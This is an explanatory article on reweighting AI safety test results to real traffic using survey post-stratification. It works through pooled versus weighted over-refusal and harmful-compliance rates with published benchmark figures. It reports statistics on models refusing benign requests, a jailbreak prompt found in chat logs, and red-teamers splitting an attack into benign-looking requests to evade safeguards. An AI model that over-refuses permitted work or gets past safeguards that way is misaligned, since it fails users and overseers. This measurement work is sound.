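# Post-stratification and importance reweighting of AI safety test results to deployment traffic

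## What a pooled refusal or compliance rate averages over

Pollsters routinely use post-stratification to correct a sample whose make-up differs from that of the population. Suppose retired people make up half of a poll's respondents but only a fifth of the electorate, and vote differently from everyone else. The raw average then gives their answers too much weight. The pollster can correct this without interviewing anyone new by averaging the answers within each group and weighting each average by that group's share of the electorate. Safety tests of AI assistants have the same problem, because the mix of prompts in a test set differs from what users send, usually on purpose and often by a very wide margin.

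Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to text. Their developers train them to decline some requests. A *refusal* is a reply that declines to engage, and *compliance* is a reply that does what the user asked. Whether either is good or bad depends on the request, so Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) separated benign prompts from toxic ones and sorted replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 openly available models.

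A model can therefore fail in two ways. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of benign requests that the model refuses. A stock example, repeated in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program. *XSTest* (2023), an early test suite for over-refusal, called the problem "exaggerated safety" and attributed it to models reacting too strongly to particular words and phrases. The *harmful-compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils.

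Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across 21 models between the rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of unsafe output on toxic ones (r = −0.03), so a high refusal rate does not show that a model is safe. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the line between safe and unsafe, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and gave unsafe output on 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of benign prompts and giving unsafe output on 11.70% of toxic ones. Reports should therefore give the two rates separately, each with a description of the prompts used to measure it.

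### A suite of 1,000 prompts

The builders of a hypothetical test suite for an AI assistant divide requests into four categories, which survey statisticians call *strata*, so that every request falls in exactly one. Ordinary requests are for things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Sensitive but benign requests involve a worrying subject but have a good reason behind them, as when a carer asks which painkillers are dangerous together. In plainly harmful requests, the user asks outright for help with something like stalking a former partner. In disguised harmful requests, the user seeks the same kind of help through a short story or by claiming to be a police officer.

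The *request mix* is the share of each category in real deployment traffic, and the *test mix* is the share of each category among the test prompts.

| Category | Request mix | Test prompts | Test mix | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 200 | 20% | 1 refused | 0.5% |
| Sensitive but benign | 2.5% | 300 | 30% | 24 refused | 8.0% |
| Plainly harmful | 0.45% | 400 | 40% | 12 fulfilled | 3.0% |
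| Harmful and disguised | 0.05% | 100 | 10% | 20 fulfilled | 20.0% |

Evaluators usually summarise such a run with *pooled rates*, which divide the number of failures by the number of prompts. The assistant refused 25 of 500 benign prompts, an over-refusal rate of 5.0%, and fulfilled 32 of 500 harmful ones, a harmful-compliance rate of 6.4%. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure.

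A pooled rate has weights in it, although nobody who divides 25 by 500 has the sense of choosing any. Write nₖ for the number of prompts in category k, rₖ for the failure rate in that category, and n for the total number of prompts. The failures in category k number nₖ × rₖ, so

pooled rate = Σ (nₖ / n) × rₖ

and each category's rate counts in proportion to its share of the test set. For over-refusal, 40% of the benign prompts are ordinary and 60% are sensitive:

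0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 8.0% = 0.2% + 4.8% = 5.0%

Nearly all of the 5.0% comes from the sensitive prompts. For harmful compliance,

0.8 × 3.0% + 0.2 × 20.0% = 2.4% + 4.0% = 6.4%

and here the disguised prompts, a fifth of the harmful half, supply well over half of the total.

Now let the builders write 400 ordinary prompts and 100 sensitive ones instead. The assistant behaves exactly as before in each category, and its pooled over-refusal rate drops to 2.0%. With 100 ordinary and 400 sensitive it rises to 6.5%. None of these is the wrong answer to a sum. They are averages over different collections of prompts, and the builders picked the collections. (With the request mix as weights both of the suite's pooled rates come out lower, over-refusal much lower.)

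Pooling benign and harmful prompts is even worse. If we count every harmful prompt that the assistant did not fulfil as a refusal, it refused 493 of the 1,000 prompts, or 49.3%. Another assistant could have the same overall refusal rate by refusing 100 benign prompts and 393 harmful ones, which would give it an over-refusal rate of 20% and a harmful-compliance rate of 21.4%.

### Where the weights come from in practice

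Builders seldom base a test mix on traffic, and they often use round numbers and equal cells. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a comparison of refusals across languages, drew 100 prompts per benchmark and language, with 25 from each XSTest type that it used, such as homonyms and figurative language. Equal counts are sensible for studying each type, but presumably far fewer than a quarter of real requests involve a homonym that could be misread. Sometimes the reason for the mix is purely practical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, with 300 questions in each of seven categories. Its builders cut it to that size, and removed items with highly sensitive keywords, to fit the content filters and rate limits of commercial models. Because of these access limits, an average over all the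 questions in the subset gives each category a weight of one seventh.

The choice of prompts can greatly change a published refusal rate. Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal in Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on several benchmarks. It refused 2.80% of the prompts in BOLD, a set of harmless openings taken from Wikipedia, 4.22% on XSTest, and 11.12% on OR-Bench. These rates span a fourfold range for the same model, so choosing one of them as its over-refusal rate means choosing a kind of prompt.

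They found the same problem within a single benchmark when they compared refusals across demographic groups. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so a group that appears more often in toxic prompts collects more refusals even if the model treats all groups alike. To correct for this, they took each group's refusal rates on benign and toxic prompts and averaged them using the same shares for every group. This changed some figures by as much as 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for the European model Teuken. Post-stratification uses the same arithmetic. But the shares came from the benchmark itself, so the correction makes groups comparable with each other without adjusting for how the benchmark differs from real traffic.

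Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity score based on shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A second score based on meaning gave almost the same result. This is decent evidence that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary chat, as most people would expect. Kaur notes that it does not show whether they resemble what real attackers send, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could settle the question.

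### Why test sets are heavy in hard prompts

Drawing test prompts at random from traffic takes too much work when a category is rare. A random draw of 1,000 requests from the traffic in the table would contain about 970 ordinary requests, 25 sensitive ones and four or five plainly harmful ones. More often than not, it would contain no disguised requests. To collect 100 of those, the builders would have to search some 200,000 requests and recognise the disguised ones, which is the difficult part, whereas writing 100 by hand takes a few days.

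A second reason is that a small test can only detect failures that happen fairly often. Kaur calculates the chance that a model with a true failure rate above zero gets through a test without failing. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, that chance is 0.5% for a model that fails once in 100 prompts and 59.4% for one that fails once in 1,000. If the test builders use their 520 prompts where they expect the model to be weak, a clean result is informative, and a failure gives the developers an example to work on.

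In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe the industry's pre-release tests as collections of prompts that developers select for being difficult, severe or adversarial. They distinguish two purposes that such tests usually serve at once. The first is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations very unlikely to arise in production. The second is to find out what kinds of misbehaviour a new model has and how frequent each will be after release. They consider existing tests crucial for the first purpose but poor for the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that error rates on its deliberately challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

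A hard test set is good for measuring how often a model fails on a given kind of request, and whether it fails less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful prompts across 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%. Most of that gap came from one area, illegal substances, where the newer model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. A developer can act on that finding, but the 1.67-point gap is harder to interpret, since a set with half as many prompts about drugs would presumably have shown a smaller one.

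Even the ranking of two models on the same test set can depend on the test mix. Suppose a second model refuses 3 of the 200 ordinary prompts and 15 of the 300 sensitive ones. Its pooled over-refusal rate is 3.6%, lower than the invented assistant's 5.0%. But it refuses ordinary requests three times as often, and those make up 97% of what people send. If one model does better in every category, no choice of weights can reverse the order. When each model does better in some categories, the pooled comparison depends on how many prompts of each kind the test builders wrote.

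### Three denominators

Both the weights and the denominators of published rates cause confusion. Safety rates are currently reported as failures per benign request, per harmful request, or per request of any kind. Rates with different denominators can differ by factors of hundreds and still be consistent with each other.

Anthropic uses the first two denominators. Its over-refusal rate is a share of benign prompts (0% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt), and its harmless response rate is a share of harmful ones. Subtracting the 94.67% harmless response rate from 100% gives a harmful-compliance rate of 5.33%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the third. It forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy, counting harmless turns such as requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. These rates don't show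 which company's model is safer, even though 5.33% is about 600 times 0.0086%. Anthropic's rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, across many kinds of harm and on prompts that Anthropic chose, while OpenAI's measures how often one kind of harm occurs across all traffic.

A *per-request rate* is the number of failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds. Multiplying the harmful-compliance rate by the share of requests that are harmful gives the per-request rate of harmful compliance. In the invented traffic that share is 0.5%, so each percentage point of harmful compliance among real harmful requests adds 5 failures per 100,000 requests. The over-refusal rate hardly changes when converted, because 99.5% of requests are benign.

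Yu and colleagues did this kind of conversion on real data. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark with categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, and multiplied each category's failure rate by its share of WildChat, another public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused similar shares of the benchmark's prompts about sexual content (50.0%) and about violence and extremism (48.9%). But sexual content accounts for 5.93% of WildChat and violence and extremism for 0.79%, so the estimates are about 2,965 and 404 failures per 100,000 requests, a sevenfold difference. Yu and colleagues offer these only as rough magnitudes because WildChat has sampling biases of its own. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that GPT-4o would fail on real requests in each category as often as on the benchmark's. A gap this large could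 persist despite a fair amount of error in both the category shares and the failure rates.

Unlike the other two rates, the per-request rate changes when the users change. If an assistant gains ten million new users who only want help with homework, its harmful failures per 100,000 requests will fall, even though the model is as willing as before to help a stalker. Someone planning how many human reviewers to hire still needs the per-request rate, because it gives the number of bad replies to expect. The harmful-compliance rate is a better guide to whether the model itself has improved, provided that the mix of harmful requests has stayed the same.

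## The post-stratified rate, computed step by step

A pooled rate weights each category by its share of the test prompts. To estimate how often an assistant will fail in deployment, keep the measured failure rates and replace those weights with shares of real traffic. Write Wₖ for category k's share of traffic and, as before, rₖ for the failure rate that the evaluators measured in it. Then

post-stratified rate = Σ Wₖ × rₖ

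where the sum runs over every category. Survey statisticians describe the step as "counting each category in proportion to its size in the population", in the words of *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (1997).

The shares must add up to 1 across the requests the rate covers. An over-refusal rate covers only benign requests, so ordinary requests get a weight of 97 / 99.5, or about 97.5%, rather than their 97% share of all traffic.

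### The 1,000 prompts, reweighted

Counts are easier to follow than shares, so suppose the invented assistant receives 100,000 requests, split among the categories as in the request mix. Suppose also that it fails in each category at the same rate as in the test.

| Category | Requests | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97,000 | 0.5% | 485 refused |
| Sensitive but benign | 2,500 | 8.0% | 200 refused |
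| Plainly harmful | 450 | 3.0% | 13.5 fulfilled |
| Harmful and disguised | 50 | 20.0% | 10 fulfilled |

The assistant wrongly refuses 685 of the 99,500 benign requests, an over-refusal rate of 0.69%, where the pooled rate was 5.0%. It fulfils 23.5 of the 500 harmful requests, a harmful-compliance rate of 4.7%, where the pooled rate was 6.4%. The formula gives the same results without the counts:

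over-refusal = 0.975 × 0.5% + 0.025 × 8.0% = 0.49% + 0.20% = 0.69%

harmful compliance = 0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 20.0% = 2.7% + 2.0% = 4.7%

Reweighting to deployment traffic cuts the over-refusal rate by a factor of seven, but the harmful compliance rate by only about a quarter. The first correction is larger because the test set overrepresents sensitive requests much more than disguised ones. Sensitive requests are 60% of the benign test prompts but 2.5% of benign traffic, while disguised requests are 20% of the harmful test prompts and 10% of harmful traffic.

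Weighting also changes where the refusals come from. Sensitive prompts supplied nearly all of the pooled 5.0%, but ordinary requests supply 485 of the 685 refusals expected in traffic. A developer who looked only at the pooled rate would work on questions about painkillers, even though most refused users wanted something like a recipe. However, the 485 is extrapolated from one refusal in 200 ordinary prompts. If the assistant had refused none of them, the weighted rate would be 0.20%, and if it had refused two, the rate would be 1.18%.

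Reweighting can also reverse a comparison. The rival model from the previous section had the better pooled over-refusal rate, 3.6% against 5.0%. In traffic it would refuse 1,455 ordinary requests and 125 sensitive ones per 100,000, which makes its over-refusal rate 1.59%, more than twice the first assistant's 0.69%. (Three refused ordinary prompts against one is thin evidence for that ordering too, but it is the ordering that the data suggest.)

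Analysts often do the same calculation prompt by prompt, because statistical software usually takes a weight for each row of data. Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, gives the weight as the sample size times the category's population share, divided by the number of sample members in the category:

weight of a prompt in category k = n × Wₖ / nₖ

Each ordinary prompt in the suite gets a weight of 1,000 × 0.97 / 200 = 4.85. A sensitive prompt gets 0.083, a plainly harmful one 0.011 and a disguised one 0.005. The weights of all 1,000 prompts add up to 1,000. The one ordinary refusal therefore counts as 4.85 refusals, and the 24 sensitive refusals together count as 2. The total is 6.85 per 1,000 requests, which is the same 685 per 100,000. Most of the suite contributes little to this over-refusal figure, which depends heavily on the 200 easiest prompts.

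### Where the method comes from

Pollsters often learn which group a respondent belongs to only by asking. Someone who dials random phone numbers cannot choose in advance to call 200 retired people, because the numbers do not show people's ages. Casady and Valliant, in *Conditional Properties of Post‐Stratified Estimators Under Normal Theory*, therefore describe post-stratification as using data "not available at the design stage" of a survey. Valliant (1993), in *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation*, says that post-stratification can reduce variance, and can also reduce bias when the list the sample is drawn from misses part of the population. Builders of safety tests want the reduction in bias because they deliberately overrepresent rare requests in their test sets, but correcting for this may well make their estimates less precise.

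In a phone poll, the number of retired respondents depends on chance. Doss, Hartley and Somayajulu (1978), in *An Exact Small Sample Theory for Post-Stratification*, derived the bias and exact variance of a post-stratified estimate for small samples, where that chance variation matters most. Holt and Smith (1979) recommended judging precision with the group sizes held fixed at those in the sample. This is the natural choice for a test suite, because its designers chose the group sizes of 200, 300, 400 and 100 prompts.

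Holt and Smith open with stratified sampling, which they call "one of the most widely used techniques in sample survey design" (quoted in a reader's comment on the blog post *Survey Statistics*, 2025). The designers divide the population into categories before sampling, then sample from each category separately. They can include extra people from a small category and correct for this afterwards with weights, using the same sum as above.

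The builders of the invented suite fixed the categories and the number of prompts in each before writing any prompts, as they would for a stratified sample. But they wrote the prompts themselves instead of drawing them at random from each category. Random drawing justifies treating the rate within a category as an estimate for the whole category, and without it that has to be assumed. A hand-written test set is closer to a convenience sample or other non-representative data, which *Poststratification*, a guide for users of the statistical program Stan, describes post-stratification as a way of adjusting.

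A designer could avoid weights by giving each category a number of prompts in proportion to its traffic, so that the pooled rate is already the traffic-weighted average. Yu and colleagues suggest this as one remedy for safety benchmarks. With the shares they use for four kinds of harmful content, a set of 1,000 harmful prompts would contain about 858 on sexual content, 114 on violence, 20 on hate and 7 on self-harm. Seven prompts are far too few to measure how a model handles self-harm, so it seems better to include enough prompts in each category and apply the weights afterwards.

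Epidemiologists use the same sum to compare populations, and call it direct standardisation. A town full of pensioners has a higher death rate than a university town, even if the death rate at each age is the same in both. To compare them fairly, an epidemiologist averages each town's age-specific death rates using the same standard age distribution as weights, which need not be the distribution of either town. The manual of the statistics program Stata says that the method "allows the comparison of rates that come from different frequency distributions", and refers users of post-stratification to it as a similar adjustment.

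The distinction matters when two products have different users. Suppose a health information service runs the invented assistant, and a fifth of its benign requests are sensitive. The post-stratified over-refusal rate there is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8.0% = 2.0%, against 0.69% in the general traffic. Each figure is a correct forecast of over-refusal for that product's users, but the two are a poor basis for comparing models, because both products run the same one. The difference disappears when both rates are computed with one standard mix. Al Hasan and Biswas's correction for demographic groups was direct standardisation in this sense.

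### Two assumptions

Let Rₖ be the assistant's failure rate on the real requests of category k. Its true failure rate in deployment is then

true rate = Σ Wₖ × Rₖ

which holds by arithmetic for any division of requests into categories that do not overlap. The evaluators know neither Wₖ nor Rₖ. They put in an estimate of each share, and they put in the test rate rₖ for Rₖ. The method therefore assumes that the shares are right and that the test prompts in each category represent the real requests in it. (If the errors happened to cancel, the answer would be right by accident.)

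The traffic in this example is invented, so its category shares are correct by definition. A real operator has to estimate the shares by sorting a sample of conversations into the categories, and most outside researchers have no conversations from the product they are testing.

The weighted rate assumes that the assistant fails on the builders' 100 disguised prompts as often as it does on real disguised requests, just as a poll assumes that the retired people who answered vote like those who did not. The prompts can differ from real ones in length, spelling or anything else, as long as the average failure rate is the same. That is still a strong assumption to make about invented prompts. If the builders were more ingenious than the average stalker, the true rate for that category is below 20% and the weighted 4.7% is too high. Reweighting can't correct this, because it changes only the proportions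 of the categories, not the prompts within them.

Evidence suggests that the choice of prompts within a category can greatly change the measured failure rate. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates AIR 2024, the benchmark behind the published calculation below. It keeps the 314 original risk categories, adds 21, and uses newly generated prompts for all of them. The same grader scored replies to the old and new English prompts from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.69 to 0.49, while Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.91. The 21 new categories are too few to explain drops of that size. So for some models, we can infer rather little about the failure rate from the category alone, and even with exact traffic shares we would not know which set of prompts is closer to what users send.

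### A published calculation, reworked

Yu and colleagues apply this estimator to 20 models in the comparison that supplied the previous section's two figures for GPT-4o. None of the models is newer than mid-2024, so the numbers illustrate the method but should not be used to judge current products.

The failure rates come from AIR 2024. Its grader gives each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for harmful compliance, and the refusal rate is the share of replies that score 1. The traffic shares come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). *WildChat* gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats recorded, collected about a million conversations, and ran OpenAI's moderation tool over them. The tool flagged 5.93% for sexual content, 0.79% for violence, 0.14% for hate and 0.05% for self-harm.

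Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused 68.8% of the prompts about sexual content, so its failure rate is 31.2%, and

0.312 × 0.0593 = 0.0185

or about 1,850 failures per 100,000 turns. The table gives the estimates by Yu and colleagues for six models, converted to failures per 100,000. The column of totals and the column of average refusal rates, which weights the four categories equally, are additions to their figures.

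| Model | Average refusal rate | Self-harm | Hate | Sexual content | Violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90.2% | 0 | 9 | 1,032 | 121 | 1,162 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89.6% | 1 | 7 | 1,150 | 120 | 1,278 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.9% | 5 | 25 | 1,174 | 164 | 1,368 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 4 | 15 | 1,773 | 182 | 1,974 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.1% | 1 | 13 | 1,850 | 136 | 2,000 |
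| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.3% | 1 | 20 | 1,815 | 216 | 2,053 |

Yu and colleagues remark that their reframing "preserves model rankings", which is true within each of their four categories because they multiply every model's failure rate by the same share. They print the categories side by side without adding them up, so the remark is fair for what they print. Adding the categories to get a single number for each model changes the order. Claude 3 Opus ranks third of the 20 models with equal weights but fifth by total failures.

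Gemini 1.5 Pro overtakes Opus by 26 failures per 100,000, which is too small a gap to take seriously. Llama 3 8B overtakes Opus by 632, even though Opus refused more often in three of the four categories. The exception is sexual content, which has 86% of the combined weight; Llama refused 80.2% of those prompts and Opus refused 68.8%. If the other three shares didn't change, Opus would have a lower total than Llama only if sexual content fell from 5.93% of traffic to below 0.4%. No set of weights could put Opus ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet, because Sonnet refused more often in all four categories.

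The four shares add up to 6.91% of traffic, so dividing a model's total by 6,910 gives its failure rate over those four categories alone. For Opus, that rate is 28.9%, compared with 14.9% under equal weights. Reweighting lowered both of the invented assistant's rates, but it nearly doubles Opus's rate because Opus did worst on the kind of content that users asked for most. The pooled rate from a test set with too many hard prompts is therefore not necessarily an upper bound on the failure rate in deployment.

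The failure rates behind the totals probably overstate harmful compliance, because any answer short of a clear refusal counts as a failure, including ambiguous answers that score 0.5. The rates also come from English prompts only, but English makes up only 53% of the turns in WildChat.

The labels come from two different systems, which is a serious problem for this kind of calculation. AIR 2024 takes its categories from regulations and company policies, and its prompts are meant to elicit harm. OpenAI's moderation tool detects certain kinds of content in a message, so it may flag a violent scene in a novel even though no policy forbids the scene. Yu and colleagues leave out one of the tool's categories, harassment, which accounts for 0.70% of WildChat, nearly as much as violence, so the totals omit any failures there. The tool can also flag a message under several categories. Its five categories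 add up to 7.61%, but Zhao and colleagues report that it flagged 6.05% of user turns in all, so adding the columns probably counts some turns twice.

Even the share for sexual content is uncertain by about a tenth. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues say that sexual content accounts for 88.51% of flagged user turns, which works out to 5.4% of all user turns rather than 5.93%. In their breakdown by category, they do not say whether the figures cover users' turns, the chatbot's, or both. An error of this size would not change the ranking of Opus and Llama.

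The age and origin of the traffic could distort the estimate much more. The conversations date from April 2023 to the end of April 2024, and about three quarters of them were with GPT-3.5. Users reached the service without an account, through a site popular with programmers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted people with toxic requests. One jailbreak prompt, written to make the chatbot ignore its restrictions and produce pornography, occurs 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users.

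Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation tool over other collections, so we can repeat the calculation with different weights. In ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish, sexual content makes up 0.08% and violence 0.06%, and the other two categories round to zero. With those shares, Claude 3 Opus has a total of about 35 failures per 100,000 instead of 2,000, and it ranks fourth. GPT-4o's sevenfold gap between sexual content and violence shrinks to 40 failures for sexual content and 31 for violence.

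People who publish their chats presumably leave out the embarrassing ones, so ShareGPT probably understates sexual content, just as WildChat probably overstates it. This weakens the claim by Yu and colleagues that their example shows a "robust qualitative phenomenon". Traffic shares can still change what one concludes from a benchmark, but the finding that users encounter far more sexual content than violence depends on whose conversations one counts.

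Yu and colleagues give no intervals around any of these figures, although they criticise AIR 2024 for publishing refusal rates without them. Adding the columns also treats every failure as equally bad, so an explicit story counts for as much as encouragement to self-harm. In a separate calculation, they address this by multiplying failure rate and prevalence by a third factor for severity. For copyright violations, they could take that factor from the damages that American courts had awarded. It's hard to see where a comparable figure for self-harm would come from.

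When *AIR-BENCH Live* ran the 2024 prompts on two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both scored a perfect 1.00 because filters in front of the models blocked every prompt. The failure rate is therefore zero in every category, so the weighted rate of harmful compliance is zero for any request mix. Any benign requests the filters block would raise the over-refusal rate, but *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how many they block.

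## Defining categories that fit both the test set and the traffic

Post-stratification needs categories that fit both test prompts and real requests. The four categories of the invented suite are easy to write down, but sorting real requests into them is harder. Many of the category lists that evaluators use to plan tests fit real traffic badly.

Every request needs a category. The 314 categories of AIR 2024 are all kinds of risk, so a request for a recipe fits none of them. A list like that needs one more category for everything else, which will be by far the largest in ordinary traffic. The categories also can't overlap, unlike the moderation tool's labels for WildChat.

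Evaluators must label test prompts and real requests by the same procedure. The test suite's builders know which prompts are harmful requests disguised as fiction because they wrote them, but someone labelling traffic sees only a short story. The safest method is to mix the test prompts with real requests and have the same people, or the same classifier, label them all without knowing the source of each. If a fifth of the disguised prompts are labelled as ordinary, the builders' "disguised" category doesn't match the one used to label traffic.

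Categories are easier to apply to both the test set and the traffic when fixed rules define them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that target different proteins. A prompt is benign if its target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. It is borderline if the protein comes from an organism that needs the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. It is dual-use if the target is a toxin or a protein from an organism on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Anyone could apply these rules to a real request that names a protein, before a model answers it.

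### Keeping the reply out of the label

Labellers often see the whole exchange and may use the reply to categorise a doubtful prompt, which can change the measured rates even when the assistant's behaviour stays the same. The invented assistant refused 24 of the 300 sensitive but benign prompts. Suppose a labeller takes a refusal as a sign that something was wrong with the request, and moves half of the refused prompts to a harmful category. The sensitive category now has 12 refusals in 288 prompts, so its over-refusal rate drops from 8.0% to 4.2%. The 12 relabelled prompts also count as harmful requests that the assistant rightly declined, so the pooled harmful-compliance rate improves slightly, from 32 in 500 to 32 in 512.

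In the extreme case, the estimate no longer depends on the new model. Suppose an operator sorts last month's harmful requests into those that the old assistant fulfilled, which were 8% of them, and those that it did not. The evaluators then sort the new assistant's test results in the same way. Its failure rate is bound to be 100% in one category and 0% in the other, so

0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 0% = 8%

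and this would be the answer whether the new assistant had fulfilled 32 of the 500 harmful test prompts or only one.

Some published category lists describe replies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tracked 19 kinds of failure in OpenAI's models. One was "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a superficial web search as if the search tool were a calculator. Such labels work for counting failures in a representative sample, as Sheahan and Carroll did, but they can't serve as strata.

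Categories can use information from outside the text, such as which product a request came through, which the operator logs, if that information exists before the model replies. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and tests those rules on a separate set of prompts. Requests from these users can therefore have their own category, as long as the test prompts include the same age information.

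### Requests that are hard to place

A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask about a toxic compound in the same words, so their requests have to share a category. The natural choice is an "ambiguous" category for requests that fit an innocent purpose and a harmful one about equally well. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 requests are ambiguous, one in a hundred of those comes from a poisoner, and the assistant refuses 10% of the 200. It then turns away about 20 students and helps about two poisoners. Both counts are guesses because nobody can observe what share of the requests comes from poisoners, whereas the 10% refusal rate is measured. It seems better to publish the refusal rate for ambiguous requests separately and exclude them from both the over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates.

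(The invented suite has no ambiguous category. Its disguised requests must therefore all contain something that gives them away, such as a short story whose plot somehow needs a real woman's home address.)

Evaluators can sometimes sort requests by a visible feature instead of by intent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 divides requests to find software vulnerabilities by what the user supplies. Source code suggests a defender, and a compiled program more often suggests an attacker, because attackers usually don't have the source. Anthropic acknowledges that some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons, so this is only a rough guide to intent. But two labellers should nearly always agree on what the user supplied, more often than they would agree on intent.

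Translation poses a different problem, because the harmful words may not be the user's. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 0.868 on difficult conversations about hate, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate disallowed content, a use its policies permit. If such a request is labelled as a harmful prompt, a model fails for translating the text and passes for refusing, even though the refusal is an over-refusal. Labellers should classify these requests by what the user wants done. Translating a hateful leaflet then belongs with the sensitive but benign requests, unless the user reveals a harmful purpose, such as wanting to send the translation to a neighbour as a threat.

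A conversation can also start harmlessly and turn harmful. Labellers should judge each message using only that message and the conversation before it. Labelling a whole conversation by its worst message would make the label depend on the assistant's replies, because they affect what users write next. For example, a user who opens with a slightly odd question may give up if the assistant refuses, leaving a conversation that looks benign, but may go on to ask for something much worse if it answers.

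Anthropic tests such conversations with simulated users. Its tests on influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, have 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The user's deceptive purpose emerges gradually. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so any traffic weight would have to be a share of conversations, not of single requests.

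Some attacks don't show up in any one conversation. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic, reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, without revealing the overall aim to the model. A careful labeller would call each request benign, so a weighted rate will miss this kind of attack however good its weights are.

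The last awkward case is a request that fits two policies, such as an insulting message about a colleague's religion, which is both harassment and hate. Suppose a sample of traffic contains 60 requests that count as harassment and 40 that count as hate, with 15 in both groups. Adding the groups counts those 15 twice and gives 100 requests instead of 85. A priority order solves this by putting each request in only one category. If hate comes first, there are 40 requests in the hate category and 45 in harassment. The order hardly matters for the arithmetic, but it has to be the same for tests and traffic. The rules in *RefusalBench* need a priority order too, since an organism can meet both the borderline and the dual-use conditions. Labellers should still record both labels, so that evaluators can give the 15 requests their own category if they have an unusual failure rate.

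### The axes in use

Current tests divide prompts along at least five axes.

| Axis | Examples | Can a labeller see it before the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy area | OpenAI (9 areas), Anthropic (16), AIR 2024 (314) | Yes, though some requests fit two areas |
| Apparent intent | Anthropic (harmful, benign, ambiguous) | Only as far as the text reveals it |
| Difficulty | OpenAI (a set of challenging prompts) | No, it takes results from earlier models |
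| Language | Anthropic (7 languages) | Yes |
| Product or user | Anthropic (API, claude.ai), OpenAI (agents, users under 18) | Yes, with the operator's logs |

OpenAI's nine policy areas are violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, harassment, extremism, hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. Lists like this follow a company's rules, which helps with enforcement, but the failure rate may vary more with some other factor. Fable 5.1's harmful-compliance rate was 5.33% through the API (the interface for programmers) with no system prompt, but Anthropic measured 0.47% with the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai. A breakdown by policy area alone would miss this difference. If half of an operator's harmful requests arrived each way, the overall rate would be 2.9%, far from both published figures.

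Categories can also differ in what counts as a failure. Anthropic grades its multi-turn tests with a separate rubric for each area and warns against comparing scores across risk areas. Averaging those scores with traffic weights would combine several definitions of failure in one number.

### Difficulty strata

OpenAI built its challenging set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Nobody can tell just by reading a real request whether it belongs in such a set. Difficulty works better as a category when the population is a fixed list of prompts, as it was in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* by Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025). They studied whether writing style affects models' scores on tests of story comprehension, common sense and data-science programming. A language model rewrote the test prompts in the style of 1,200 invented people, and ten models answered them.

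The rewriting model, Gemma 3 27B, declined to rewrite 21% of the common-sense prompts and 10% of the programming ones, and Truong and colleagues also threw out rewrites that no longer contained the information needed to answer. If hard prompts drop out more often than easy ones, the remaining set is too easy and the scores are too high.

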